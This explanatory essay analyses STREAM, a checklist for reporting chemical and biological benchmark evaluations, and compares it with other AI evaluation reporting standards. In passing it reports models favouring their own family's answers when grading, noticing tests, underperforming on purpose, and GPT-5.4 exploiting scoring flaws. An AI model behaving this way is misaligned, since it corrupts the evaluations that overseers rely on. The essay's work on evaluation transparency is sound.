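STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) covers elicitation, baselines and safeguards, none of which has a field in the original model card. It applies only to benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 in August 2025, with 28 criteria, a rubric for grading reports against them, invented examples of good reporting and a three-page template for developers to fill in.

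### From a critique of OpenAI to a checklist

STREAM grew out of Luca Righetti's attempt to check a safety claim about OpenAI's model o1-preview. When OpenAI released the model in September 2024, it concluded that o1-preview could not give novices meaningful help with making a chemical or biological weapon, because they would still lack hands-on laboratory skills. Righetti, who later co-wrote STREAM, examined the evidence for this claim in a 2024 post for the blog Planned Obsolescence.

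OpenAI had relied on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti argued that these could support the conclusion only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly failed them. The final model scored 81% on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI gave no human score, but the test's designers had found that experts with access to Google scored about 79%. A near-final version scored 69% on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, for which OpenAI also gave no expert score.

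The model did clearly worse than experts only on Cloning Scenarios, a test about copying and combining pieces of DNA, where it scored 39% against their 60%. But the experts had used specialised DNA software that the model lacked. The questions were also hard enough that a model could fail them and still be useful to a beginner. Righetti could not tell from the report whether o1-preview met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Righetti also credited OpenAI with publishing enough to make the exercise possible, because other companies published much less.

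Before drafting STREAM, the team set four goals. Developers should have to give real information to meet the standard, and meeting it should take little more work than a rigorous evaluation already does. The standard should not require hazardous or proprietary details, and different graders should usually reach similar results. STREAM's three lead authors then separately extended Righetti's checklist, adding items based on faults they had noticed in recent model reports and details they had found useful for interpreting results, and merged their drafts. To make developers give real information, the team replaced vague questions about how they built a test with narrow ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key.

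Next, 23 outside experts commented on the draft. The team chose them for their experience with transparency standards, designing chemical and biological evaluations, or researching misuse. Finally, five people used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response. McCaslin and colleagues do not report how often the five agreed, although STREAM calls for such a figure when a developer's test relies on human graders.

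### What the team saved and lost by not voting

This was consultation, not a Delphi process. McCaslin and colleagues describe no ratings, no feedback between rounds and no vote.

Consultation mainly saved time. STREAM came out in August 2025 and discusses model reports from that spring, whereas the radiology checklist FLAIR appeared almost two years after the newest study its developers had reviewed. Consultation also made it easier to write a detailed standard. The rubric divides the 28 criteria into more than 100 elements, and few panellists would rate them all carefully in two or three rounds.

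The team was left without evidence of how many of the 23 experts supported each criterion. After consulting biosecurity experts, outside evaluators and people familiar with testing at major AI companies, it also adapted or removed criteria flagged as potentially sensitive, but it did not list these changes. A Delphi study that followed ACCORD would have had to disclose every item the organisers changed or removed. A list of rejected items would be especially useful here because some of them may have covered what companies least wanted to publish.

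The paper's acknowledgements list 28 people, including two of the co-authors, for feedback and discussions, but do not identify the 23 reviewers. None of the eight authors lists an AI company as an employer, but two work at SecureBio, which designs some of the benchmarks that STREAM covers.

### The six groups of criteria

| Group | Number of criteria | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
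| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and type of weapon the test concerns, which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and an example question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions, answer format and scoring, and origin of the answer key, plus three criteria for human graders and three for automated ones |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards in place, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
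| Model performance | 3 | The main score, its uncertainty and the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Three criteria for tests with a human baseline and two for tests without one |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, expected improvements, the time available for review, and disagreements |

No test is subject to all 28 criteria, because some of them are alternatives. The six criteria on graders do not apply to a multiple-choice test, since no one has to judge the answers. Three of the six usually apply to a test with written answers, and which three depends on whether people or a language model graded it. A developer also either describes a human baseline or explains why there is none.

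Fourteen criteria outside these two groups apply to every test, as do three on test construction. A multiple-choice test without a human baseline therefore has 14 + 3 + 2 = 19 applicable criteria, and a test with written answers and a human baseline has 14 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 23. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, by three of STREAM's authors, applies the checklist to real reports, and its totals for individual tests fall within this range.

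All the required information has to be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's designers published expert scores in their own paper and the developer doesn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit for a baseline. Without this requirement, readers may have to look up the scores in other papers, as Righetti did to discover that o1-preview had matched the expert score on ProtocolQA. Few readers of a long report will do that for every test.

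The criteria on test construction cover small details that can affect results, such as the answer format. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has an easier version, in which the model picks one answer, and a harder one, in which it has to find every correct answer. OpenAI used the easier version for its report on the model o3, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, which it recommends, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version may have reached its ceiling and hidden the improvement. Under STREAM, developers must state the answer format and, for full credit, disclose and justify any departure from the designers' method.

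The answer key matters for a similar reason. Righetti cites a finding that only 43% of the virology questions in MMLU, a widely used general knowledge benchmark, were free of errors. If a test has many faulty questions, even a perfect expert will score well below 100%, and a model that scores 69% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it seems. STREAM therefore requires developers to identify who designed the test and, for full credit, to state whether anyone checked the key.

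### Scores that rule a capability in or out

Some tests are so easy that a model failing them almost certainly lacks the capability in question, and others are so hard that a model passing them almost certainly has it. McCaslin and colleagues call the scores that justify these conclusions "rule out" and "rule in" thresholds.

One of STREAM's invented examples is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% can hardly give expert advice in a real laboratory, so the developer treats such a score as strong evidence against the capability. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the capability, because picking the right option is much easier than guiding someone through an experiment, so the developer would need further tests. Readers could easily misread a report that gave the 60% threshold without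 explaining this difference.

For partial credit, a developer must say whether the test could provide strong evidence in either direction. For full credit, it must also give the scores that would count as strong evidence, explain why it chose them, and say whether it set them before or after running the test. The timing matters for the same reason it does for the consensus threshold in a Delphi process.

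STREAM makes an exception for tests that contribute little to the safety assessment. A developer that states this openly gets full credit without giving any thresholds. This spares developers from inventing thresholds for minor tests, but it also lets them decide that a test was minor after seeing an alarming result, because the rubric only covers when thresholds are set.

### Agreement between graders

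Many dangerous-capability tests ask for a written answer, such as a laboratory procedure, and two competent biologists may disagree about whether it would work. STREAM requires developers who use human graders to describe the graders' qualifications, their instructions, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how closely they agreed.

For full credit, the developer should normally report agreement as a statistic. One of those that McCaslin and colleagues suggest is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

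κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each passed as many answers as they actually did but picked them at random. Suppose two biologists each pass 80 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 90. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the answers by chance. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Most of the 90% agreement would be expected by chance because both graders passed most of the answers.

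A developer can get partial credit just by stating that agreement was high, even though this leaves readers to guess what counts as high.

When a language model grades the answers, the developer must name the model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another automated grader. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that models recognise answers from their own family and grade them more favourably, so a developer has particular reason to check when the grader is one of its own models. In their invented example, three microbiologists grade a random tenth of the answers, and their grades correlate at about 0.8 with the automated ones. A developer that made no such comparison can still get full credit by briefly explaining why.

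### Uncertainty and the choice of score

STREAM requires developers to report the number of times they ran the test and a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, for every main score. Developers can choose which measure to use, which can cause problems because scores vary for different reasons.

Suppose a developer runs the same 100 questions ten times, and the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points. An interval based only on this variation would extend less than two points either side of the average. But it would ignore that another 100 questions on the same subject might have been harder or easier. For a single run with a score of 62%, that second source of uncertainty alone gives a margin of about 9.5 points. A developer could report either interval as a "95% CI" and get full credit. A revised criterion could require developers to state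 which kind of variation their interval covers.

Developers also choose which score to present. The average shows how a model usually performs, while the best run may be more relevant to safety, since a single dangerous answer could cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues expect both to be informative in most cases but don't require both, so a developer can satisfy the criterion with an average alone.

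The criterion on alternative conditions makes it harder to hide a high score. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, a model averages 47% under standard conditions and 53% with extra software around it. It reaches 64% when it also gets more computing resources and the developer keeps the best of five attempts. A report that gave only the first figure would greatly understate what a determined user could achieve. For full credit, the rubric in the paper's appendix requires the developer to state whether the report includes the highest score from any condition and whether the developer checked the training data for the test questions. Neither requirement is in the main text, so a developer who follows only that text could lose marks without knowing why.

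### Human baselines

A developer that reports a human baseline must state the number of participants, their scores, how much time they had and what resources they could use. It must also give their field and their education or relevant experience, rather than only calling them "experts". Full credit requires further details, including how the developer recruited the participants, how uncertain their average score is and what incentives they had to do well.

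These details matter because human scores depend on effort and tools, just as a model's do. Bored or rushed virologists will set a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous. On Cloning Scenarios, the experts' software raised their scores but not the model's, which made the model look less dangerous. Developers must disclose important differences of this kind to get full credit under STREAM.

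Expert baselines are often imprecise because experts are scarce and expensive. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical baseline of 15 specialists who earn $200 an hour plus bonuses and have eight hours for the test. The specialists average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 72%. With this baseline, a developer whose model scored 58% could not confidently conclude that it performs below expert level.

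A developer that has no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. Acceptable reasons include cost, legal restrictions and tests on which earlier models have already far outscored experts. The easiest comparison is with older models, but McCaslin and colleagues warn of a ratchet effect. If each of six successive models scores five points higher than the last, the developer can report a modest improvement each time, even though the total gain is 30 points.

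STREAM suggests that expert judgement may provide a better reference point, especially if the developer collects it systematically, for example through a Delphi process. In its example, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. This panel would judge what a test score means for risk, which is a different task from choosing checklist items.

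### Results that would have changed the conclusion

Setting a threshold for each test does not determine how a developer should combine the results into one judgement. A developer could run six tests, find three of the results worrying, and still conclude that the risk is moderate. Readers would not know whether four or even six worrying results would have changed that conclusion.

STREAM requires developers to describe what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion, particularly what would have led them to a higher risk level. For full credit, they must also disclose whether they registered this interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible outside body. In the paper's example, the developer had told the British and American government institutes that it would raise the risk level if at least three of five conditions held. These included the model outscoring the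 average expert on two or more benchmarks, and access to the model raising novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.

A company might object that it weighs the evidence as a whole and can't reduce its judgement to a formula. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* accepts that there can be good reasons for this approach, and recommends that companies publish an indicative set of results without binding themselves to it, so that they can change their interpretation as new information arrives. That seems a fair compromise, because a company that changed its mind would have to explain why, which is harder than never having committed to anything.

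Developers must also state whether notable uncertainties or disagreements arose while they interpreted the results. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, three of the eight members of a safety team dispute the risk rating, and the report summarises their objections and how the company dealt with them. This could be very useful to outsiders, but it depends heavily on the developer's candour, because readers can't tell when a report leaves out an objection the way they can when it leaves out a baseline.

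The other criteria on interpretation cover the overall conclusion, a forecast of near-term improvement and the time that staff had to consider the results.

### How the grades work

Each criterion has a list of "minimum" elements and a further list for "full credit". A criterion is "satisfied" and gets 1 point if the report includes every minimum element and all or most of the rest. It is "partially satisfied" and gets 0.5 if the report includes every minimum element but not enough of the rest. Otherwise it gets 0.

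Extra information usually can't make up for a missing minimum requirement. If a developer gives a confidence interval, the minimum includes its confidence level. A report that gives a score of "62%, interval 52 to 72, from one run" gets 0 for uncertainty because it doesn't state that this is a 95% interval. A report that includes "95%" but leaves out the number of runs gets 0.5. This rule makes grading more predictable, but it can penalize small omissions heavily.

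Graders assess the first five groups separately for each chemical or biological test, and the group on interpretation once for the whole report. Section 6 of the paper defines no total score or pass mark for a report, and suggests displaying the grades as a coloured chart instead. But McCaslin and colleagues do not consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short of "satisfied" on any criterion. They included the half-point to recognise incomplete efforts made in good faith.

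STREAM sensibly gives no total score. A sum would give reporting the number of test questions the same weight as reporting what evidence would have changed the conclusion, so a company could collect points on the easy criteria and advertise a respectable average. Others can still add up the grades to get a single number, which is easier to put in a headline than a chart.

Graders also have to use their judgement. For *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, two analysts independently graded most of the tests, then met with a third to settle their differences. They decided the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. All three had helped write STREAM, so people who know it less well would probably disagree more often.

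### Grading an invented test summary

Suppose a developer publishes this summary of its own virology test. The model answered all 100 equally weighted questions, each with five options and one correct answer. Its mean score was 62%. The developer switched off the model's filters for biology questions and tested a snapshot from a month before release, not the released model.

The summary contains no example question, no measure of uncertainty and no comparison with people or other models. It also gives no estimate of how the snapshot's abilities differ from those of the released model. These are the grades on seven of the criteria:

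| Criterion | What the summary provides | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Example question and answer | Nothing | 0 |
| Number of questions | All 100 in the test | 1 |
| Answer format and scoring | Five options, one correct, equal weight | 1 |
| Model version | Earlier snapshot and its safeguards, but no estimate of the difference from the released model | 0.5 |
| Main score | Mean of 62%, with no reason for choosing the mean | 0.5 |
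| Uncertainty and number of runs | Nothing | 0 |
| Comparison in place of a human baseline | Nothing | 0 |

The grades add up to 3 out of 7, but STREAM is inconsistent about how to grade the main score. Its main text requires a reason for the choice of summary statistic, while the rubric in its appendix does not require one for a mean. A grader who used the rubric would give the main score 1 point, for a total of 3.5.

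The developer could raise most of the low grades by adding a few sentences. It could print a typical question and its answer, with any hazardous details removed. It could also state that the score came from one run with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 72%, and that the released model scored two points higher on another biology benchmark. These additions would raise the grades for the example question, uncertainty and model version to 1 each. If the developer also mentioned that its previous model had scored 57%, it would get 0.5 for the comparison. To get full credit, it would have to explain why that comparison is informative about the danger, which is harder.

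Nineteen criteria apply to this test because it is multiple-choice and has no human baseline, and the table covers only seven of them. The developer would also score 0 for not explaining why there was no human baseline.

### Limits of version 1

STREAM covers only chemical and biological risks. McCaslin and colleagues chose these because governments have long studied the misuse of chemical and biological agents, and because experts seemed to agree more on dangerous levels of AI capability in this area than in many others. They expect extending the standard to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement to be relatively straightforward.

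STREAM's criteria could plausibly apply to cybersecurity tests, which also involve human attackers and let developers compare models with human experts. The criteria fit less well for tests of whether a model deceives its own developers. There may be no human attacker to describe, an expert's score would mean little, and the model may behave better because it has noticed the test, a problem for which STREAM has no criterion.

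Version 1 also covers only benchmarks. It leaves out red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and uplift studies, in which some participants attempt a task with AI and others without it. A benchmark can underestimate how much a model would help a person. Righetti pointed to OpenAI's results on a set of long biology questions, on which novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with help from GPT-4o. In another report, GPT-4o apparently scored close to zero on its own, although OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring between the two reports.

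McCaslin and colleagues reply that studies with human participants need their own reporting requirements, and they offer preliminary advice based on interviews with people who have run such studies. For example, participants who are supposed to work without AI may use a chatbot at home, and in a shared laboratory one person's mistake can contaminate another's samples. McCaslin and colleagues advise researchers to report the steps they took against such problems and any notable cases. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has since addressed trials of this kind. It avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

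STREAM's restriction to benchmarks has become a more serious limitation as models have improved. A developer can rule out a capability only if its model fails an easy test, and SecureBio has already described GPT-5.6 Sol as highly capable on all its biology benchmarks. For such a model, the safety argument has to rest more on studies with people and tests of the safeguards, neither of which version 1 covers. McCaslin and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that many benchmarks were approaching saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to tell them apart.

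A developer can get full marks on STREAM for a bad test, as with any reporting guideline. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a complete report gives outsiders the information they need to recognise a bad test. They also warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

But some of STREAM's criteria require work as well as disclosure, though much less than a new experiment would. To meet them, a developer must have calculated a confidence interval, found something to compare its results with, or made a forecast.

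A harder problem is that graders see only the tests a developer chooses to publish. A company that ran six tests and documented one badly could improve its chart by leaving that test out, even if its result was the most alarming. STREAM requires developers to mention other important influences on their conclusion, but outsiders can't tell whether the list is complete. A further criterion could require developers to state how many chemical and biological tests they ran and why they left any out, so that they would have to lie to hide a test.

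McCaslin and colleagues describe version 1 as a starting point that may contain errors and expect to update it as testing methods improve. It was still the latest version in October 2025, when *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* used it, partly to identify criteria that developers might struggle to meet.

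## Other reporting checklists for safety evaluations and how they were agreed

STREAM covers only chemical and biological risks, and it has no criterion for how a company chose an outside tester or how much it paid them. Other documents fill some of these gaps. University researchers wrote Audit Cards and EvalCards. A network of government institutes and a forum of outside testers each produced a joint document, and OpenAI published advice on how outsiders should test frontier models.

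### Audit Cards

Staufer and colleagues use "audit" to mean a formal evaluation of an AI model, whether by its developer or someone else. To draft a template for audit reports, they chose 25 works on evaluation and transparency and scored each for how strongly it recommended nine kinds of information. A work got 2 points if the recommendation was a central argument, 1 if it was a minor one and 0 if it was absent. They refined the template after interviews with ten stakeholders.

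Three of the nine entries are principles for the whole report, which should justify its choices, state its assumptions and admit its limits. The other six are more concrete:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and track record
- what they tested, for what purpose, and when the findings will stop applying
- how they ran the tests and how readers should interpret the scores
- what access they had to the model, and how much time, money and computing power
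- who chose the auditors and who paid them
- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and where readers can send corrections

The information in an audit card can go into a section of an ordinary model report instead of a separate card. Staufer and colleagues refer auditors to other guidance for the details of a particular kind of test, such as a benchmark. An audit card therefore works best alongside a checklist like STREAM.

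Stating assumptions was a central argument in 23 of the 25 works surveyed, but only 12 mentioned the auditors' access and resources, and only 11 mentioned how auditors were chosen and paid. If each work had counted as a panellist's vote, with a 70% threshold, these last two items would have failed. Staufer and colleagues kept them, which seems right, because a paper on prompt design that never mentions auditors' pay has not rejected disclosing it. But this means the final list depends on the four researchers' judgement.

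They had good reason to keep the item on selection and payment. They scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025 and found nothing on the subject in 17 of them. Some of the 17 were developers' reports on their own models, where readers can guess who paid. But the 17 also included all the reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, and readers can't guess who paid for those.

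### EvalCards

EvalCards comes from 14 researchers at five European universities. Dhar and colleagues began with a few well-known papers on evaluation reports, followed citations in both directions and added keyword searches. One author noted the problems described in each of the resulting 68 papers, and two others checked the notes. The team sorted the problems into three groups: results that others can't reproduce, reports that people can't find or understand, and claims that nobody can effectively challenge.

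Dhar and colleagues propose a compact card for each model. It lists the languages and the types of input and output that the developer tested, and has a row for each benchmark showing the ability it measures, the scoring metric and the score. Separate columns hold "zero-shot" scores, for which the prompt contained no worked examples, and scores from other kinds of prompt. Further tables cover safety benchmarks and outsiders' risk assessments. The researchers also want developers to link each card to a form for disputing its claims, name the team that will respond and publish a timetable for its decisions.

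They filled in sample cards from public information. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, lists 63 languages and 11 capability benchmarks, six of them with no metric. The tables for safety tests and outside assessments contain only "N.A." This gap is much easier to spot in a card than in a long report, but a reader can't tell from "N.A." whether the developer ran no safety tests or ran some and kept the results private.

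The card for another model, OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, gives a single safety score of 80.6, also without naming a metric. The format has no columns for a margin of error, a human baseline or the state of the safeguards, so even a complete row omits much of what a reader needs to interpret a dangerous-capability evaluation. Developers could add these details in the footnotes, but the card has no prompt for them. Dhar and colleagues call the format preliminary and recommend testing future versions with the people who will read them.

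### The government network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) worked towards its guidance in stages. In 2025, members met researchers and company representatives in San Diego. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points the members agreed on and five open questions. The UK, as the network's coordinator for the year, committed to leading work on a fuller document.

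The result builds on a draft by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The public could comment on that draft until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network completed its own text in time for a July meeting in Seoul, which companies and civil society groups also attended. The ten members that support the text are publicly known, but UK AISI's description of the meeting does not mention votes, rejected proposals or objections from members, so outsiders don't know what any member gave up to reach agreement.

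The guidance distinguishes between what testers should document and what they should report. Testers should document:

- every change they made to the prompts or settings, with the reason and the effect
- the settings they tried and discarded
- how they divided the questions between tuning and the final test
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to bypass them
- the number of attempts at each question and how they combined the results

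Testers should also keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. The network explains that records of discarded settings let others judge whether a test was fair, but it doesn't say testers must publish them. It uses the word "report" for only a few items, including the purpose of the evaluation, the reasoning effort, the uncertainty of the results and any signs in the model's output that it had detected that it was being tested. Read literally, the guidance lets a tester keep most of the records private.

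As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. Scoring only the kept questions is fairer than scoring all of them but much less precise, and a report should make that loss of precision clear. If a tester kept 25 of 100 questions and the model scored about 62% on them, the margin of error would be roughly 19 percentage points either way, compared with 9.5 for all 100. NAAIMES notes that a tester with a very large set of questions needs a smaller share for tuning.

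The guidance contains no report template. In February, the members agreed that templates are an effective way to make evaluations transparent, but people at the San Diego meeting could not agree on how flexible a template should be. The July text leaves out two other points from the February list, which were that reports should describe each evaluation separately and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.

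The network leaves several questions open, including which practices testers should prioritise when money is short, whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are acceptable, and how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when its output doesn't show it. Individual institutes have offered answers to some of the broader questions. France's institute, for example, advises testers to start with the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it.

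Canada's institute proposes a minimum list for all evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* The list covers the evaluation's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and potential conflicts of interest. The joint guidance has no item on conflicts of interest. The post is closer to a reporting checklist than the guidance that all ten members agreed on, but it represents only one member's view. It refers readers to a report template by CAISI and warns that overly rigid standards could encourage people to game them.

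### AEF-1 and SecureBio's rules

The companies that outside testers assess also control the testers' access, a problem that a checklist for developers doesn't address. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR reported at the time that such evaluators had no uniform rules and faced an imbalance of power.

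The nonprofit research lab Transluce hosted the public launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, in San Diego. Transluce's announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*, promised a new standard for independent evaluations and listed speakers from organisations including METR, SecureBio and RAND. The Forum's standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The Forum's members developed it and apply it to themselves, so it records what testers think they need from companies, but it doesn't show that companies or readers of the testers' reports agree.

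SecureBio, which helped to develop AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks companies for a model snapshot as close as possible to the planned release, and for another without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards. In its public reports, it states which versions it received, for how long, and whether the access was too limited for a proper assessment. A tester can't force a company to provide a model, so when a company refuses, the tester reports which conditions, such as "sufficient access", were not met.

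SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but it never accepts money that depends on the results, and it discloses in each public report whether it received funding. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. The company sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but has no right to remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio leaves anything out, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

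Some of SecureBio's rules go beyond AEF-1. SecureBio keeps a set of questions that it shares with nobody and compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other questions, because a model that does much better on the others may have seen them in training. It gives companies only overall scores, so that they can't train a model to pass particular questions. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's when it can, which makes it harder for the company to quote a reassuring result out of context.

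Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises how AEF-1 handles conflicts of interest. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to a testing organisation can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines a tester assessing a company he co-founded, having given his shares to his sister, who still works there. During the assessment, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

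Tighter disclosure rules could cover job offers, relatives and donors, but another of Bak-Coleman's objections is harder to address. Any tester who depends on a company's goodwill for access to its next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. Disclosing this would only tell readers what they could already assume. Removing the incentive would require someone other than the company to decide who gets access.

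*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which the AI Evaluator Forum had already published in September 2026, sets stricter terms for testers who work inside a company. Its more than 100 signatories call for these testers to have full editorial control and no other significant business with AI companies, and for frontier companies not to own or govern the testing organisations. They also want companies to let testers disclose where their conclusions differ from those of other testers or the company's staff. Signing the open letter shows support for the whole text, but not whether a signatory would defend each condition if a company objected to it.

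### OpenAI's playbook

*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, gives a developer's view of the same work. It sets out OpenAI's own recommendations, which the company hoped would inform national and international standards. It argues that readers first need to know what a test was meant to establish, because the right method depends on the claim. A tester might want to find out the most a model can do, compare several models under equal conditions, or check whether safeguards withstand an attack.

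The difference matters most for the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of a long task and retry after a mistake. Using the same harness for every model can make a comparison fair but may hide what one of them could do with a better harness. A small computing budget can also hide what a model could do. OpenAI cites tests by UK AISI in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance on hacking tasks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on the models' ability.

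OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of a success where testers can measure it. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a hacking task and each attempt costs $20. An attacker would need 20 attempts on average, for a total of $400. An attacker may easily be able to afford that, even though a 5% success rate sounds reassuring.

The playbook also recommends that testers report how they checked for problems that could distort a score. A model may refuse questions, have been trained on the answers, underperform on purpose or exploit a flaw in the scoring. For example, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers discounted successes that the model had obtained by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

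Altogether, OpenAI recommends that reports include:

- the claim the test was meant to support
- the content of the tasks
- the model, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget
- the elicitation methods
- the checks for distorted results

Some of this advice goes against a developer's obvious interest, because stronger elicitation tends to make a model look more dangerous. But the list has no entry for who paid the tester, how long the tester had access or whether the company could edit the findings. OpenAI is well placed to explain how a harness changes a score, but these omissions show why a developer shouldn't write the whole checklist. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive.

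### Where the documents agree

| Document | Who wrote it | How they decided | What a report covers | Main items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Eight researchers, mostly at nonprofits | Own draft, comments from 23 experts | Chemical and biological benchmarks in a model report | Score thresholds, elicitation, baseline, uncertainty, evidence that would change the conclusion |
| Audit Cards | Four researchers | Survey of 25 works, ten interviews | One audit | Auditors, access, selection and payment, review, assumptions |
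| EvalCards | 14 university researchers | Review of 68 papers | All published evaluations of one model | Languages, benchmarks, metrics, prompts, outside assessments |
| NAAIMES guidance | Government institutes from ten members | Meetings and a joint text that builds on a US draft | One automated evaluation | Purpose, record of elicitation, safeguards, provider, uncertainty |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Members of the AI Evaluator Forum | Joint development by testers | One outside assessment | Access, funding, control of the analysis, methods, omissions |
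| OpenAI playbook | OpenAI | The company's own recommendations | One outside evaluation | Claim, harness, budget, elicitation, checks for distorted results |

All six documents call for a description of what the testers tested and how. All except EvalCards also cover whether the safeguards were on. This agreement is good evidence that people who run evaluations consider these details basic, because governments, testers and a developer have different reasons to ask for them.

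However, the agreement among these six documents is less independent than it appears. Staff of METR and SecureBio helped write STREAM, and both organisations had speakers at the Forum's launch. Samira Nedungadi, a SecureBio researcher, helped write STREAM and spoke at the launch. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is a former acting director of CAISI, and the NAAIMES guidance started from a CAISI draft.

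The documents differ more on who did the testing. Audit Cards and AEF-1 cover funding and conflicts of interest, but the NAAIMES guidance and OpenAI's playbook don't. The guidance and the playbook do cover a model's awareness that it is being tested. STREAM, Audit Cards and AEF-1 have no specific item for it. A developer that followed only one of these documents could leave out something that another treats as essential.

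Several useful items each appear in only one of the six. EvalCards has a field for the languages tested, which matters because safeguards that work in English may fail in another language. Audit Cards has an item for when the findings will expire, for example after further training or a change in how people use the model. The NAAIMES guidance covers the settings that testers tried and discarded, and OpenAI suggests giving the cost of a success. STREAM requires developers to describe what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion. A combined checklist could include all five with little overlap, but the extra work might not be worthwhile.

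### The missing Delphi study

None of these groups used a Delphi process to make that decision. As of December 2026, no published reporting checklist for AI safety evaluations appears to have come from formal Delphi rounds.

Speed is probably part of the explanation, because new models arrive every few months and their developers can't wait years for a checklist. But the voting doesn't have to take long. Saeri and colleagues completed three rounds on AI risks in about three months, while the network of government institutes, which held no such rounds, took more than six months to get from its San Diego meeting to a finished text. Drafting items and recruiting a panel add time to a Delphi study, but other procedures also need a draft and people to comment on it.

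The shortage of suitable experts may be a bigger obstacle. Many people with first-hand experience of safety evaluations work for the organisations that wrote these documents. If they joined a panel, they would often be rating their own proposals.

Secrecy makes this worse. A panellist who knows that a company skips an important check may be unable to mention it, even in an anonymous comment, because so few people know about it that the comment could identify them. The other panellists would then rate the item without hearing the best argument for including it.

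There is also little outside pressure to hold a vote, because AI companies have no equivalent of a medical journal to decide which checklist they should follow. Government institutes and testing organisations can use their own documents immediately, so they gain less from a panel's endorsement than academics would.

A Delphi study could still help answer a question the network left open: what testers should do first when they can't do everything. Its organisers could ask panellists to choose ten items from these six documents and publish each group's choices separately. The results could reveal disagreements that can't be seen in the existing documents, for example if testers ranked the length of their access near the top and company staff left it out.

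## Reporting on proprietary systems

A developer that follows any of these checklists will reach items it does not want to answer publicly. It may call the missing details "confidential" in its report, but that word can cover three different concerns, each of which needs a different remedy.

### Three reasons to withhold a detail

An information hazard is a detail that could help someone do harm, such as a full question and answer from a test of weapons knowledge or a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. The developer can remove it from the public report and show the full version to a few vetted people, for example at a government institute. If the detail concerns a weakness in the model, the developer can also fix the weakness before publishing.

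A trade secret is a detail that could help a competitor, such as a technique that makes a model much better at long tasks. A developer can usually show it to an outsider who isn't a competitor and signs a confidentiality agreement. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest letting a few members of an audit team read such material on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share directly. Many trade secrets lose their value as competitors catch up, so a developer could promise to publish them after a year or two. Such a delay would be too short for information about pathogens, which can stay dangerous for decades.

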